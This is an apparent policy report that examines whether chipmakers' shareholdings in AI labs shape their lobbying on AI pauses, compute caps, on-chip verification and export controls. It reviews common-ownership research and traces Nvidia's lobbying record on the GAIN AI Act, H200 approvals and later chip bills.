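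Tecu (2021), in *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years*, lists three assumptions behind the theory that common ownership reduces competition: competitors earn more when they compete less, owners try to maximise the total value of everything they own, and firms take their owners' interests into account. The third assumption is doubtful for Anthropic, whose suppliers hold non-voting shares. But it matters less for lobbying, because a chipmaker can ask a government for a rule without the lab's help.

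Tecu argues that every shareholder should want their firm to join a cartel if it is legal and covers the whole industry, but that people who own several members gain more from it and have more reason to hold it together. A compulsory pause would resemble such a cartel in that it would stop every lab from spending money to overtake the others. Tecu also notes that investors in an industry's suppliers or customers may want the opposite of what the theory predicts, and chipmakers are suppliers to the labs.

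### Evidence from airlines and drug startups

Azar and colleagues tested the theory on US airlines. They treated each route between two airports as a separate market and checked whether fares rose when the airlines flying it came to have more shareholders in common. They found that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership, which is a lot for an industry whose average net profit margin was 4% in 2015. Passenger numbers fell as common ownership rose, which makes it less likely that growing demand caused both the investments and the higher fares.

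A second test used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, a competing fund manager. Airline shares were a small part of both portfolios, so the purchase probably had nothing to do with expected fares. But it increased common ownership more on some routes than on others, and fares rose more on the routes with the larger increases. The test implied that common ownership as a whole raised fares by 10% to 12%, and that the purchase itself had added about half a percent. The *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2018.

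Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argue that the link between common ownership and fares is probably spurious. The original study's measure of common ownership combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of the route. When Dennis and colleagues replaced the ownership data with made-up data, the link to fares remained, but it disappeared when they instead replaced the market shares. The link also weakened when they changed the assumption about how much control shareholders have over a bankrupt airline, and at least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied.

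Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that the placebo test does not hold market shares fixed as intended, because the placebo is strongly correlated with them. Tecu also reports that the original result grows stronger when the bankrupt periods are left out. Other researchers have used models that calculate fares and market shares together, and one such study found no effect of common ownership while another found one. The effect on fares may well be real, but this evidence is too disputed to support a confident prediction about another industry.

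The airline work closest to the chipmakers' situation is by Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, who also count what an airline's shareholders own in other industries. In their model, a firm's markup, meaning the part of its price above cost, is proportional to

market share + (1 − market share) × weight on rivals − weight on other industries

The weights measure how much the firm values other companies' profits because its shareholders also own those companies. For a firm with a quarter of its market and no common owners, the expression equals 0.25. A weight of 0.4 on rivals raises it to 0.55. Adding a weight of 0.3 on other industries brings it back to 0.25, cancelling the effect of the shareholders' stakes in rivals. The airline data fit this pattern, with fares rising with common ownership inside the industry and falling with common ownership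 across industries.

In the model, an expanding industry benefits other industries by raising the relative price of what they sell. A chipmaker benefits more directly, because labs that expand buy its chips. This is a reason to expect chipmakers to favor expansion even more strongly, although nobody has measured whether they do.

Fares are also a poor guide to research. Taylor, Li and Liu (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, studied drug startups and found that venture capitalists who own competing startups hold back projects and withhold funding at the startup that is behind. The effect was stronger where research cost more, which is consistent with investors wanting to avoid paying for the same work twice. A similar effect in AI would reduce the number of labs in the race without slowing the leader.

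Eldar and Grennan (2023), however, found that when changes in the law made it easier for investors to hold stakes in competing businesses, startups that shared an investor with others in their industry raised more capital and failed less often. AI labs would spend much of that extra capital on chips, which suggests that common ownership could speed up the race between them.

### Caps and reporting thresholds

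A cap on training compute might cost a chip seller very little while other buyers are waiting for chips, because final training runs are a small part of labs' computing. Labs could still run experiments and serve more customers. The seller's main worry would be losing the demand that the largest runs create for the newest hardware.

The labs' shareholders have more to lose. A cap set at the size of today's largest training runs stops the leading labs from going bigger but lets the others catch up to that size. The leaders would have to stay ahead through better methods and data. Some pauses would have the same effect. Gan notes that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked labs to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Weaker labs could have kept going until they reached that level.

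A cap would save shareholders some money, because labs could no longer try to outdo each other with ever larger training runs. But it is the policy most likely to move a chipmaker with large stakes in the leading labs from mild dislike to serious opposition.

A reporting threshold costs both imaginary companies far less, since large labs can easily pay for the paperwork. The burden on newcomers would probably be small too, although people often suspect that established companies welcome such rules because they burden newcomers. The imaginary training run from the start of this report needs about 84 million chip-hours, which cost $252 million at an assumed $3 an hour. If reporting costs $2 million, it adds less than 1%, and a newcomer that stays below the threshold pays nothing.

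The threshold would cover more developers over time if legislators never raised it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, the same run would cost about $88 million after four years, and filing the required report would add 2.3%. That extra cost is still unlikely to keep many competitors out. Heavier duties, such as outside audits or a licence, could protect established labs much more. A chipmaker might also oppose a harmless reporting rule because it expects legislators to turn the threshold into a cap later.

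### Export controls

Here the two interests clearly conflict, because a chip seller loses Chinese customers while a shareholder in American labs may gain.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the case for that gain. It argues that Chinese labs have excellent researchers but that a shortage of computing power holds them back. It cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the gaps in its controls and stopped Chinese developers from copying American models' abilities through their outputs. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has a commercial reason to say this, which also makes the essay useful evidence of what at least one lab believes would help its position.

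If tighter export controls made American labs 10% more valuable, Nvidia would gain $5 billion on stakes that cost it $50 billion. At its October margin, losing $6.7 billion of sales, about 6% of one quarter's data-centre revenue, would cancel that gain. Nvidia would also lose the sales every year but gain from the higher share value only once. Its lab stakes should make it a little less hostile to export controls, but they are much too small to make it a supporter.

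Amazon and Google would gain around $22 billion and $20 billion on their Anthropic shares. They mainly rent out their chips, so a ban on shipping hardware to China costs them less than it costs Nvidia, though they could lose some cloud customers if remote access were limited. If stakes in AI labs shaped chipmakers' politics, Amazon and Google should be friendlier to export controls than Nvidia.

Export controls cost Nvidia little in the short term, while other customers are queuing for its chips. The lasting danger to Nvidia is that Chinese developers get used to Huawei's chips and keep using them after the shortage ends.

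### On-chip verification

Verification technology would let outsiders check how a data centre uses its chips, for instance to confirm that nobody is training a model above an agreed size. IFP wants the American government and industry to develop it together, starting with test hardware and one fully verifiable data centre.

A chip seller would have to pay for the extra design work, and foreign buyers might avoid chips they suspect of reporting to Washington. But a government might allow exports of verifiable chips to countries where it would otherwise ban them, and the added sales could more than make up for the seller's losses.

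A lab investor's view of verification depends on which policies it would make enforceable. A joint slowdown is worth little to shareholders if a rival can secretly keep training, so an investor who wanted one would also want verification. An investor who expected a long pause or a strict cap would prefer that nobody could enforce it. Verification also has limits. Gan cites research suggesting that chip monitoring could check rules on large training runs and that cloud providers can tell training from everyday use. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, but the rule that would cost chipmakers least, moving compute from capability research to safety research, depends on that distinction.

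## When a financial interest becomes a political constituency

A company can stand to lose billions from a policy and still do nothing to oppose it. Premise 3 is that chipmakers do act politically to protect their shared material interest, which would make them a constituency.

A firm that makes cooling equipment for data centres would lose orders in a pause, but it has only an interest if it never contacts an official. If it hires lobbyists to change one clause of a bill and dismisses them after the vote, it is lobbying, but it isn't a constituency unless it keeps defending the same interest when the next bill is introduced.

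Sincere belief is hard to separate from material interest. An executive may honestly think that faster AI development will cure diseases, and may also get richer if governments agree. If the executive would make the same argument after selling every share, money isn't the reason for it. But people easily come to believe what it pays them to believe, so sincere executives can still be part of a political constituency. The financial interest matters if the company would behave differently with nothing to gain.

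Attributing chipmakers' opposition to slowing AI to their shares in AI labs, rather than to their chip sales, requires evidence that the shares caused the opposition or made it stronger.

### Why chipmakers would organise

Shared interests often lead to no action, as Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone in a large group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped pay for it, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Suppose a safety rule would benefit 100 million people by $500 each, or $50 billion in total. A $10 donation is worth it to one of them only if it raises the rule's chance of passing by at least two percentage points, which no $10 donation does.

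A very large firm doesn't have this problem. Olson called a firm with a political interest unique to itself a "group of one". Nvidia isn't the only company that a pause would hurt, but it has enough at stake to act alone. In the worked example, a six-month slowdown costs Nvidia $32.2 billion in profit on chips. A $10 million campaign would be worth its cost if it had better than a 1 in 3,220 chance of preventing the slowdown. Including the $15 billion loss on lab shares lowers that threshold to 1 in 4,720. The chip profits alone give Nvidia ample reason to lobby, so the shares might affect how much it spends but probably not whether it lobbies.

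Smaller chipmakers could leave opposing a pause to Nvidia, since their customers would also avoid the pause if Nvidia defeated it. Olson noticed that the biggest members of small groups tend to pay more than their share of the cost. In the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business lobby, about 5% of the members contributed about half the money.

Olson also thought industries were strongest on narrow questions and much weaker on those that divide a whole nation. American business had won many tax loopholes and tariffs but had failed to stop welfare laws and progressive taxation. If the same holds for AI, chipmakers should find it easier to change the terms of an export licence than to stop a pause that much of the public wants.

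### What industries ask governments for

Companies sometimes seek regulation as well as resist it. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain the rules that govern them and shape those rules for their own benefit. They offer political parties votes and resources, such as campaign money. In return they may want subsidies, controlled prices, barriers to new competitors, or help for products used alongside their own. Airlines, for example, support federal subsidies to airports.

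Greater use of AI models increases demand for chips, so even a chipmaker that owns no shares in an AI lab has a reason to lobby for the labs.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted strict limits because trucks were taking their short-distance business, while farmers wanted to use heavy trucks. Limits were looser where farms had more trucks and where rail journeys were longer. They were also looser where roads were better, which fits a public concern about road damage. These three factors accounted for half the variation between states for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, gave weaker results, and more than half of its estimates were not statistically significant.

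The economist Sam Peltzman later defended a less absolute version of the theory, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. A rule can make drugs or banks safer and still favour large companies, which can handle the paperwork more easily. So a company may benefit from a rule it did nothing to bring about.

### Who fights hardest

The central distinction in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021) is between policies that reduce an owner's income and policies that wipe out the asset behind it. Olson and Stigler put little weight on this difference. Colgan, Green and Hale call politics existential when an actor could entirely lose something of central importance to it. Oil companies resist climate policy so hard partly because their reserves, refineries and drilling technology have little use outside the oil business.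 Many financial firms own a mixture of assets and can sell the threatened ones, so they have less reason to fight.

By this standard, a pause is not existential for Nvidia, because its chips have other uses and its stakes in frontier labs cost about 1.4% of its market value in November 2026. A long pause comes closer to being existential for the labs themselves and for companies that borrowed heavily to build data centres for them, so the theory predicts the fiercest opposition from both groups.

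Owners can also change their political positions as their assets change. Some carmakers that had resisted climate policies began supporting them when they hoped to profit from electric vehicles. A chipmaker whose customers mostly ran finished models might similarly stop objecting to limits on training. Large stakes in AI labs could delay that change, because the labs' value depends on models they have yet to train.

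Colgan and colleagues expect climate policy to strengthen as the owners of property threatened by climate change also organise. In 2017, institutional investors with $22 trillion in assets wrote to the G20 governments in support of the Paris climate agreement. The owners of property that unsafe AI would damage are harder to identify in advance, so they may be slower to form a rival group.

In this theory, material interests are only a first approximation. Norway is rich in oil but relatively favourable to climate policy. Colgan and colleagues attribute this partly to its culture and partly to its having moved oil wealth into a more flexible investment fund.

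### Lobbying for suppliers, customers and holdings

There is good evidence that companies enter politics over their trading partners' troubles. Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2020), in *Supply Chain Linkages and the Extended Carbon Coalition*, identified more than 80 public coalitions on American climate policy, with over 13,000 members. Of these coalitions, 27 opposed climate action. Most of their members were outside the industries that emit the most carbon or use the most electricity, but firms that bought from or sold to heavy emitters were much more likely to join. Cory and colleagues found that the opposition as a whole, including the emitters, accounted for 66% of American lobbying on climate policy.

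The political scientist Hao Zhang found that between 2004 and 2019, American firms connected to the same foreign company tended to coordinate their lobbying on trade (*Global Giants Team Up to Control Trade Policy*, ProMarket, 2024). One of Zhang's examples is Intel and Qualcomm, which both supplied the Chinese telecoms company ZTE.

These studies support the idea that selling to AI labs is enough to bring chipmakers into politics, but they don't show what further effect owning part of a customer has.

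*The Role of Institutional Investors in Corporate Lobbying* (Jiao 2019) found that firms lobbied more when more of their shares belonged to institutional investors that also lobbied, especially if the firms faced obstacles to lobbying on their own. The investors and firms pushed for the same bills and shared lobbyists. To test whether ownership was the cause, Jiao used the regular reshuffling of the Russell stock indexes, which changes who owns a company for reasons that probably have little to do with its politics.

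*Investing in influence* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of ownership. It examines 67,541 cases between 1980 and 2018 in which an institutional investor bought at least 1% of an American company. Investors and companies can each have a political action committee, a fund that donates to election campaigns. The study compares how closely the investor's and the company's committees matched in which members of the House of Representatives they gave to, before and after the purchase. It allows for the usual preferences of each investor and company, and for widely popular politicians.

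After an investor bought a company's stock, the company was 31% more likely to give to a politician whom the investor supported, an increase of about 1.3 percentage points. The increase was nearly the same when index funds had to buy a stock because it had joined an index, so a shared political outlook is unlikely to explain the purchases. The effect reversed when investors sold all their shares. The lobbying of companies and their investors also converged after purchases.

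But the investors influenced the companies they bought into, not the other way around. The companies' donations changed more around the time of purchase than the investors' did. For AI, this would mean Nvidia changes the politics of the labs, while premise 3 requires the lab shares to change the politics of Nvidia. The investors in the study were often fund managers with dozens of large holdings, so one more company would have given them little reason to change their own donations, whereas Amazon's stake in Anthropic is a much bigger commitment.

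The mechanism may not apply to AI labs either. Companies moved closer to their investors' preferences when managers faced difficult shareholder votes, but Anthropic's suppliers hold non-voting shares. A lab might still try to please a supplier because it needs chips or more money.

Profit doesn't seem to have been the main motive, since Bertrand and colleagues found that donations moved away from politicians who mattered to the companies' business and resembled the personal donations of the investors' employees. Ideas can also spread through business ties that don't involve owning shares. Lerner and Osgood found that climate practices spread among companies with board members in common. If Nvidia's managers come to sound more like the labs' managers, conversation may have influenced them more than the investment did.

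Full ownership has a clearer effect. Cowgill and coauthors studied American mergers from 1999 to 2017 and found large, persistent increases in lobbying after companies combined. Some opened their first in-house lobbying offices. But a merger completely unites two companies' interests, and the 0.7% of Anthropic that Nvidia bought in November does not.

### Four tests for chipmakers

Any claim that lab stakes have turned chipmakers into a constituency should pass all four of these tests.

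| Test | What would pass | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The company publicly supports or opposes a specific policy | Companies may support a mild rule to avoid a strict one |
| Money or access | It pays lobbyists, funds campaigns or gets private meetings about that policy | American lobbying reports name bills but usually not which side the client took |
| Persistence | It defends the same interest across several bills, preferably under different governments | A lasting belief looks the same |
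| Difference made by the stake | It acts differently than it would have as a chip seller with no lab shares | Nobody can observe that other company |

The position test can mislead in two ways, as the oil industry shows. First, a company may support a policy to avoid a stricter one. ExxonMobil backed a modest carbon tax, which Colgan and colleagues interpret as a way to forestall a more costly policy. Second, a company may stay quiet because it faces little threat. Until the late 1990s, owners of fossil fuel assets made little effort to oppose environmentalists because governments already protected such an important industry. A chipmaker's silence on a bill that has no chance of passing is equally uninformative about its interests.

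The persistence test will take time because Nvidia's largest lab investments date from 2026, and even consistent opposition since then would cover only a short period.

### Isolating the effect of the stake

One approach is to compare a company's lobbying before and after it bought lab shares. This accounts for many things that change slowly, such as its culture and home country. But Nvidia's chip sales doubled in the year to October 2026, while AI policy became a much bigger political issue, so its lobbying would probably have grown even without the investments.

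Suppose a chipmaker's lobbying budget rises from $2 million to $8 million after it invests in a lab, while a similar company with no stake goes from $2 million to $6 million. Pressures that affected both companies probably account for $4 million of the investor's increase, which leaves at most $2 million attributable to the stake. Even that could be too much if the investor's sales grew faster, or if it bought the shares because it already planned to fight for rapid AI development. Bertrand and colleagues could study purchases that index funds made for reasons unrelated to politics, but Nvidia chooses whether to buy shares in OpenAI, and its political aims could influence that choice.

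A chipmaker without a stake in an AI lab is hard to find for comparison, because all the big American chipmakers now own part of Anthropic. Researchers could compare large stakes with small ones instead, but Amazon and Nvidia differ in much more than the size of their stakes. A company without a stake might also stay quiet because it expects Nvidia to do the lobbying, and the comparison would then exaggerate the effect of owning shares. If both companies work through the same trade association, the comparison could miss the effect altogether.

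A third comparison is between one company's responses to several policies. The most useful policies are those, such as export controls, where its interest in selling chips conflicts with its interest as a shareholder in AI labs. If a chipmaker with large stakes in labs supported tighter controls, chip sales alone would explain that support poorly.

Nvidia's opposition to the controls would prove much less, because its stakes in AI labs are too small to make it a supporter even if they had softened its views. How hard it lobbies would be more informative than which side it takes. A company might also keep quiet about one policy to win an official's help with another, or support a control to seem patriotic.

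Internal documents would help more than any of these comparisons. A memo in which a chipmaker asked its lobbyists to protect the value of its stake in a lab would be strong evidence. So would a chipmaker's lobbying for a benefit that only the lab it had invested in would receive.

### Officials who want speed anyway

Politicians and security officials have their own reasons to want rapid AI development, including economic growth, military uses and competition with China. They might reject a pause without hearing from a chipmaker. In that case, chipmakers could pass all four tests and still have no effect on policy, so premise 4 would be false even though premise 3 was true.

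Stigler faced a similar objection about America's oil import quotas, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year. Supporters said the quotas were necessary in case of war. Stigler replied that a tariff would have protected domestic oil more cheaply, because the treasury would have kept the profits that the quotas gave to refiners. National defence also doesn't easily explain why the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil input while the largest received 3.8%.

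The same reasoning applies to AI. An official who mainly fears China should want fast AI training at home, as a chip seller does, but should also want strict limits on chip exports, which the seller opposes. If a government supports both fast training and free exports, national security seems a weaker explanation for its policy, although some officials may sincerely believe that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology.

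A financial motive is harder to distinguish from sincere concern about security when the interest is in lab shares rather than chip sales. Someone who owns part of an American lab and sells no chips benefits most from fast training and strict export controls, which an official worried about security also wants.

Colgan and colleagues reply instead that governments are reluctant to damage important assets even if the owners never ask for protection. An official may favour speed partly because AI spending supports growth and share prices. Lab stakes and credit guarantees could strengthen that motive, since a pause that bankrupted a lab would also hurt the companies that had invested in it or guaranteed its debts. Chipmakers would then get the policy they want without acting as a constituency, and none of the four tests would detect this kind of influence. Researchers could look for it by comparing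 governments that have similar security worries but very different amounts of AI investment to protect.

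## The record on export controls

Export controls are a good test of whether owning shares in AI labs has changed Nvidia's politics, because its interests as a chip seller and as a shareholder conflict over them. The company was already fighting the controls before it owned much of any frontier lab.

Nvidia returned to federal lobbying in December 2022, two months after the first controls on chip sales to China, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis of disclosure filings. In May 2023 Huang told the Financial Times that the dispute over chips could do "enormous damage" to American companies. Nvidia didn't join an OpenAI funding round until 2024.

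| Date | American policy | Nvidia's response | Its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chip sales to China | Returned to lobbying in December | None |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule limits chip exports to most countries | Against | A share of OpenAI's 2024 funding round |
| April 2025 | Ban on the H20 chip, reversed in July | Against | Unchanged |
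| September to December 2025 | GAIN AI Act | Against | $100 billion plan for OpenAI; up to $10 billion pledged to Anthropic |
| December 2025 | Approval of H200 sales to China | In favour | Unchanged |
| September 2026 | Three chip bills inside the defence bill | Lobbied to remove or soften them | $30 billion commitment to OpenAI; part of the Anthropic pledge paid |
| December 2026 | The same bills, close to passing | Huang says America should get the best chips first | About $10 billion more of Anthropic |

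Nvidia began opposing export controls at least two years before it held large stakes in AI labs, so its wish to sell chips was enough reason to oppose them. The stakes could still have changed how hard it fought.

### The GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for chips. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, led the effort. The Senate passed the measure on 9 October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, but the House's version had no similar provision.

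The Act covered sales of advanced AI chips to about two dozen "countries of concern", including China. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) sets out what a seller would have had to certify to get an export licence:

- It had given public notice of the sale, and American buyers had been free to take the chips instead.
- It had no backlog of requests from American buyers.
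- It could not reasonably foresee that the sale would create such a backlog in the next 12 months.

A chipmaker could easily meet these conditions in a glut but could hardly meet them in a shortage. Nvidia maintained in 2025 that there was no shortage and that it never deprived American customers to serve others. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that July that there were more than enough chips. But by August 2026 Huang was telling investors that demand was growing much faster than Nvidia could supply. Some of the waiting customers were surely American, so the Act would by then have come close to banning sales to China.

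Brookings argued that the Act would lead Chinese buyers to offer less for chips that an American could take at the last minute, and that foreign chipmakers could use its public notices to undercut American competitors. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, by a trade lawyer at CSIS, a Washington think tank, called the Act protectionist because it also covered weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls.

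The Act's supporters included China hawks and AI safety advocates. Nvidia opposed it, and the White House took Nvidia's side. In September David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the measure, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Sacks wanted American technology to dominate world markets and warned that export limits would help Huawei.

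Huang met Trump and Republican senators separately in Washington on 3 December (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). Afterwards he told journalists that the Act was "even more detrimental to the United States" than the diffusion rule, which the Trump administration had dropped before it took effect. Lawmakers removed the Act from the defence bill soon after the meeting with Trump, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*.

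The meeting probably didn't decide much, given its timing. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported the removal at 12:50 p.m. Washington time the same day, and Sacks had been working against the Act for more than two months. This is the nearest thing in the export record to a chipmaker changing a law, as premise 4 requires, but the White House wanted the same result for its own reasons. It is unclear how much Nvidia's lobbying added.

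### Why Microsoft and Amazon backed it

Microsoft and Amazon supported the Act, according to *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by TTNews. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and Amazon had a large stake in Anthropic, so their support is consistent with the idea that owning shares in a lab makes a company more likely to support export controls.

Both companies also buy Nvidia's chips in huge quantities, so first refusal would have been useful to them even if they had never owned a share in a lab.

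Priority in buying chips may not have been the main attraction. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors in October 2025 that the company had been short of space and power rather than chips. Andrew Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, thought power might be the bottleneck at Amazon too, though chips could become one later. A company without the space or power to run more chips gains little from priority in buying them. The other possible attraction was that Chinese competitors would get fewer chips, but Microsoft and Amazon sell their own cloud services and AI products, so they would gain from weaker Chinese competition regardless of their stakes in AI labs.

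So Microsoft's support doesn't isolate the effect of its OpenAI stake. It does show that a financial tie to a lab doesn't put a company on Nvidia's side. The companies divided according to whether they wanted to sell chips to China or to buy them at home. (Amazon and Microsoft also both donate to Brookings, which published its attack on the Act anyway.)

Support for limits on remote access to chips would show a cloud company's motives more clearly. These limits give cloud companies no priority for chips and can make them lose Chinese customers, so a cloud company that campaigned for them would probably be motivated by its AI business or its shares in AI labs.

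### The H200 approvals

The administration blocked exports of the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December, about a week after Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200, one generation behind its best chips. In return the government would take 25%, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025).

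Nvidia would still make good money on these terms. At its October 2026 gross margin, a $100 sale leaves $74.80 after production costs, or $49.80 if Nvidia bears the whole government payment. About $10 million of H200 sales would have paid for all of its federal lobbying in 2025.

The payment slightly narrows the gap between Nvidia's interest in selling chips and its interest in its lab stakes. If tighter controls raised the value of those stakes by $5 billion, as in the earlier example, Nvidia would have to lose $10 billion of H200 sales to cancel the gain, compared with $6.7 billion of ordinary sales. The payment also gives the government a financial reason to permit exports, since it would collect $2.5 billion on $10 billion of sales.

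In practice, few sales followed. Feith (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that the Commerce Department had attached fairly strict licensing rules and that China had received no H200s by April 2026. Feith, a former national security official who favours tighter controls, thought Beijing might be forcing its labs to use Huawei's chips, or Chinese buyers might already be getting better chips by smuggling and renting.

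By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China. Weaker chips brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives an estimate of $50 billion for the Chinese sales lost to the controls. Nvidia is mostly fighting to regain the Chinese market.

### Congress returns to the subject

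The H200 decision annoyed many in Congress. On 19 December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would require the government to notify Congress before chip sales to adversaries. In July 2026 lawmakers moved that bill and two others into the next defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

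*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September to remove or weaken these provisions. Nvidia had made its $30 billion commitment to OpenAI seven months earlier. If large stakes in labs had softened Nvidia's opposition to export controls, some sign should have appeared by then.

Huang resigned on November 12 over a relationship with a woman suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He returned 11 days later, taking over from Kress, the interim chief executive. He has told the Senate that he gave the woman no confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. The scandal drew attention to reports that Nvidia's chips were reaching China through companies elsewhere in Asia, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) credited it with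 reviving the chip bills.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to AI chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described it as the first policy response to the scandal. Export controls traditionally apply when an object crosses a border, so a Chinese company could rent time on chips in Malaysia, or even in Virginia, and get most of the benefit without importing anything. The Biden administration restricted such rentals in its last days, and the Trump administration undid the restriction.

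The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing power.

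Three bills in Congress would go further. Faisal reports that, as of 4 December, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The act also covers remote access. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the Dutch and Japanese machines that make advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips end up. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three to the defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on the final text.

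Trump may have little choice but to sign the bill. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace that the president wants the defence money too much to veto it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, estimated the chance that at least a couple of the measures will pass at up to 65%.

Huang sounded more accommodating before the Senate Banking Committee than he had a year earlier. He said that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, which is close to the stated purpose of the GAIN AI Act (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Banks complained at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the earlier bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had expanded its export-control programmes, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*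 (Dille, 2026).

The dates suggest that the scandal was the cause. Nvidia was still lobbying against the bills in September, long after it had invested in the labs, and changed its tone only when senators of both parties were threatening subpoenas.

The episode also shows the limits of Nvidia's influence. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called Huang twice during his brief absence and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return. Nvidia was nevertheless closer to losing in Congress than it had been in 2025, despite this support and far larger investments in AI labs.

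### What the lobbying filings show

Nvidia spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and about $5 million in 2025. Much of the increase came in the third quarter of 2025, when it spent $1.9 million, three times as much as in the second, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The H20 reversal and the first fight over the GAIN AI Act happened in that quarter. Nvidia announced the $100 billion OpenAI plan only days before the quarter ended, but it must have been negotiating the plan earlier, so the timing doesn't rule out a connection to the lobbying increase.

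Nvidia's lobbying spending then declined. Quiver Quantitative recorded $1.44 million for the last quarter of 2025, from a filing that lists the defence bill and the Chip Security Act. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports $1.25 million for the second quarter of 2026, a third below the peak. Nvidia had just won on both the GAIN AI Act and the H200, which explains the decline more simply than the idea that its shares in AI labs had made it less hostile to the controls.

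AMD is a useful comparison because it also wants to sell AI chips to China, but in 2025 it had no stake in an AI lab on the scale that Nvidia planned. It spent $1.1 million on lobbying in the second quarter of that year, nearly twice as much as Nvidia, and $1.5 million in the third. In early 2026 both companies lobbied on changes to the export rules and kept their lobbying spending steady, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

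Between the second and third quarters of 2025, AMD's lobbying spending rose by $0.4 million and Nvidia's by about $1.3 million. If both companies faced the same pressures, factors specific to Nvidia, including its investments in AI labs, could explain at most the $0.9 million difference. But Nvidia also had far more Chinese revenue to win back, and its lobbying spending had been unusually low for a company of its size.

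Lobbying filings miss much of a company's influence. They don't list a chief executive's dinner with senators, and a company can also work through a trade association. CBS News reported in *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct a campaign of nearly $10.5 million, partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association. In *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, Pritchard (2026) found $4.97 million in Nvidia's own 2025 filings and could not trace $3.7 million of the CBS total. Nvidia also formed a political action committee in August 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*).

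Nvidia does well on three of the four tests for a political constituency. It has taken public positions, paid for lobbying and defended the same interest under two presidents. The fourth test is whether its stakes in AI labs made a difference, and the export record provides no evidence that they did. Nvidia's filings for late 2025 list trade policy, export controls, energy, quantum computing and workforce training, and a chip company with no lab shares might lobby on all of these.

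### Would selling more chips to China be wise?

Nvidia could be right about export controls even if its motive is selfish. Its best argument is that if Chinese developers depend on American chips, the United States keeps some leverage over them, and Huawei has fewer customers to fund its next generation of chips. Sacks worried that in five years much of the developing world might run Chinese models on Huawei hardware.

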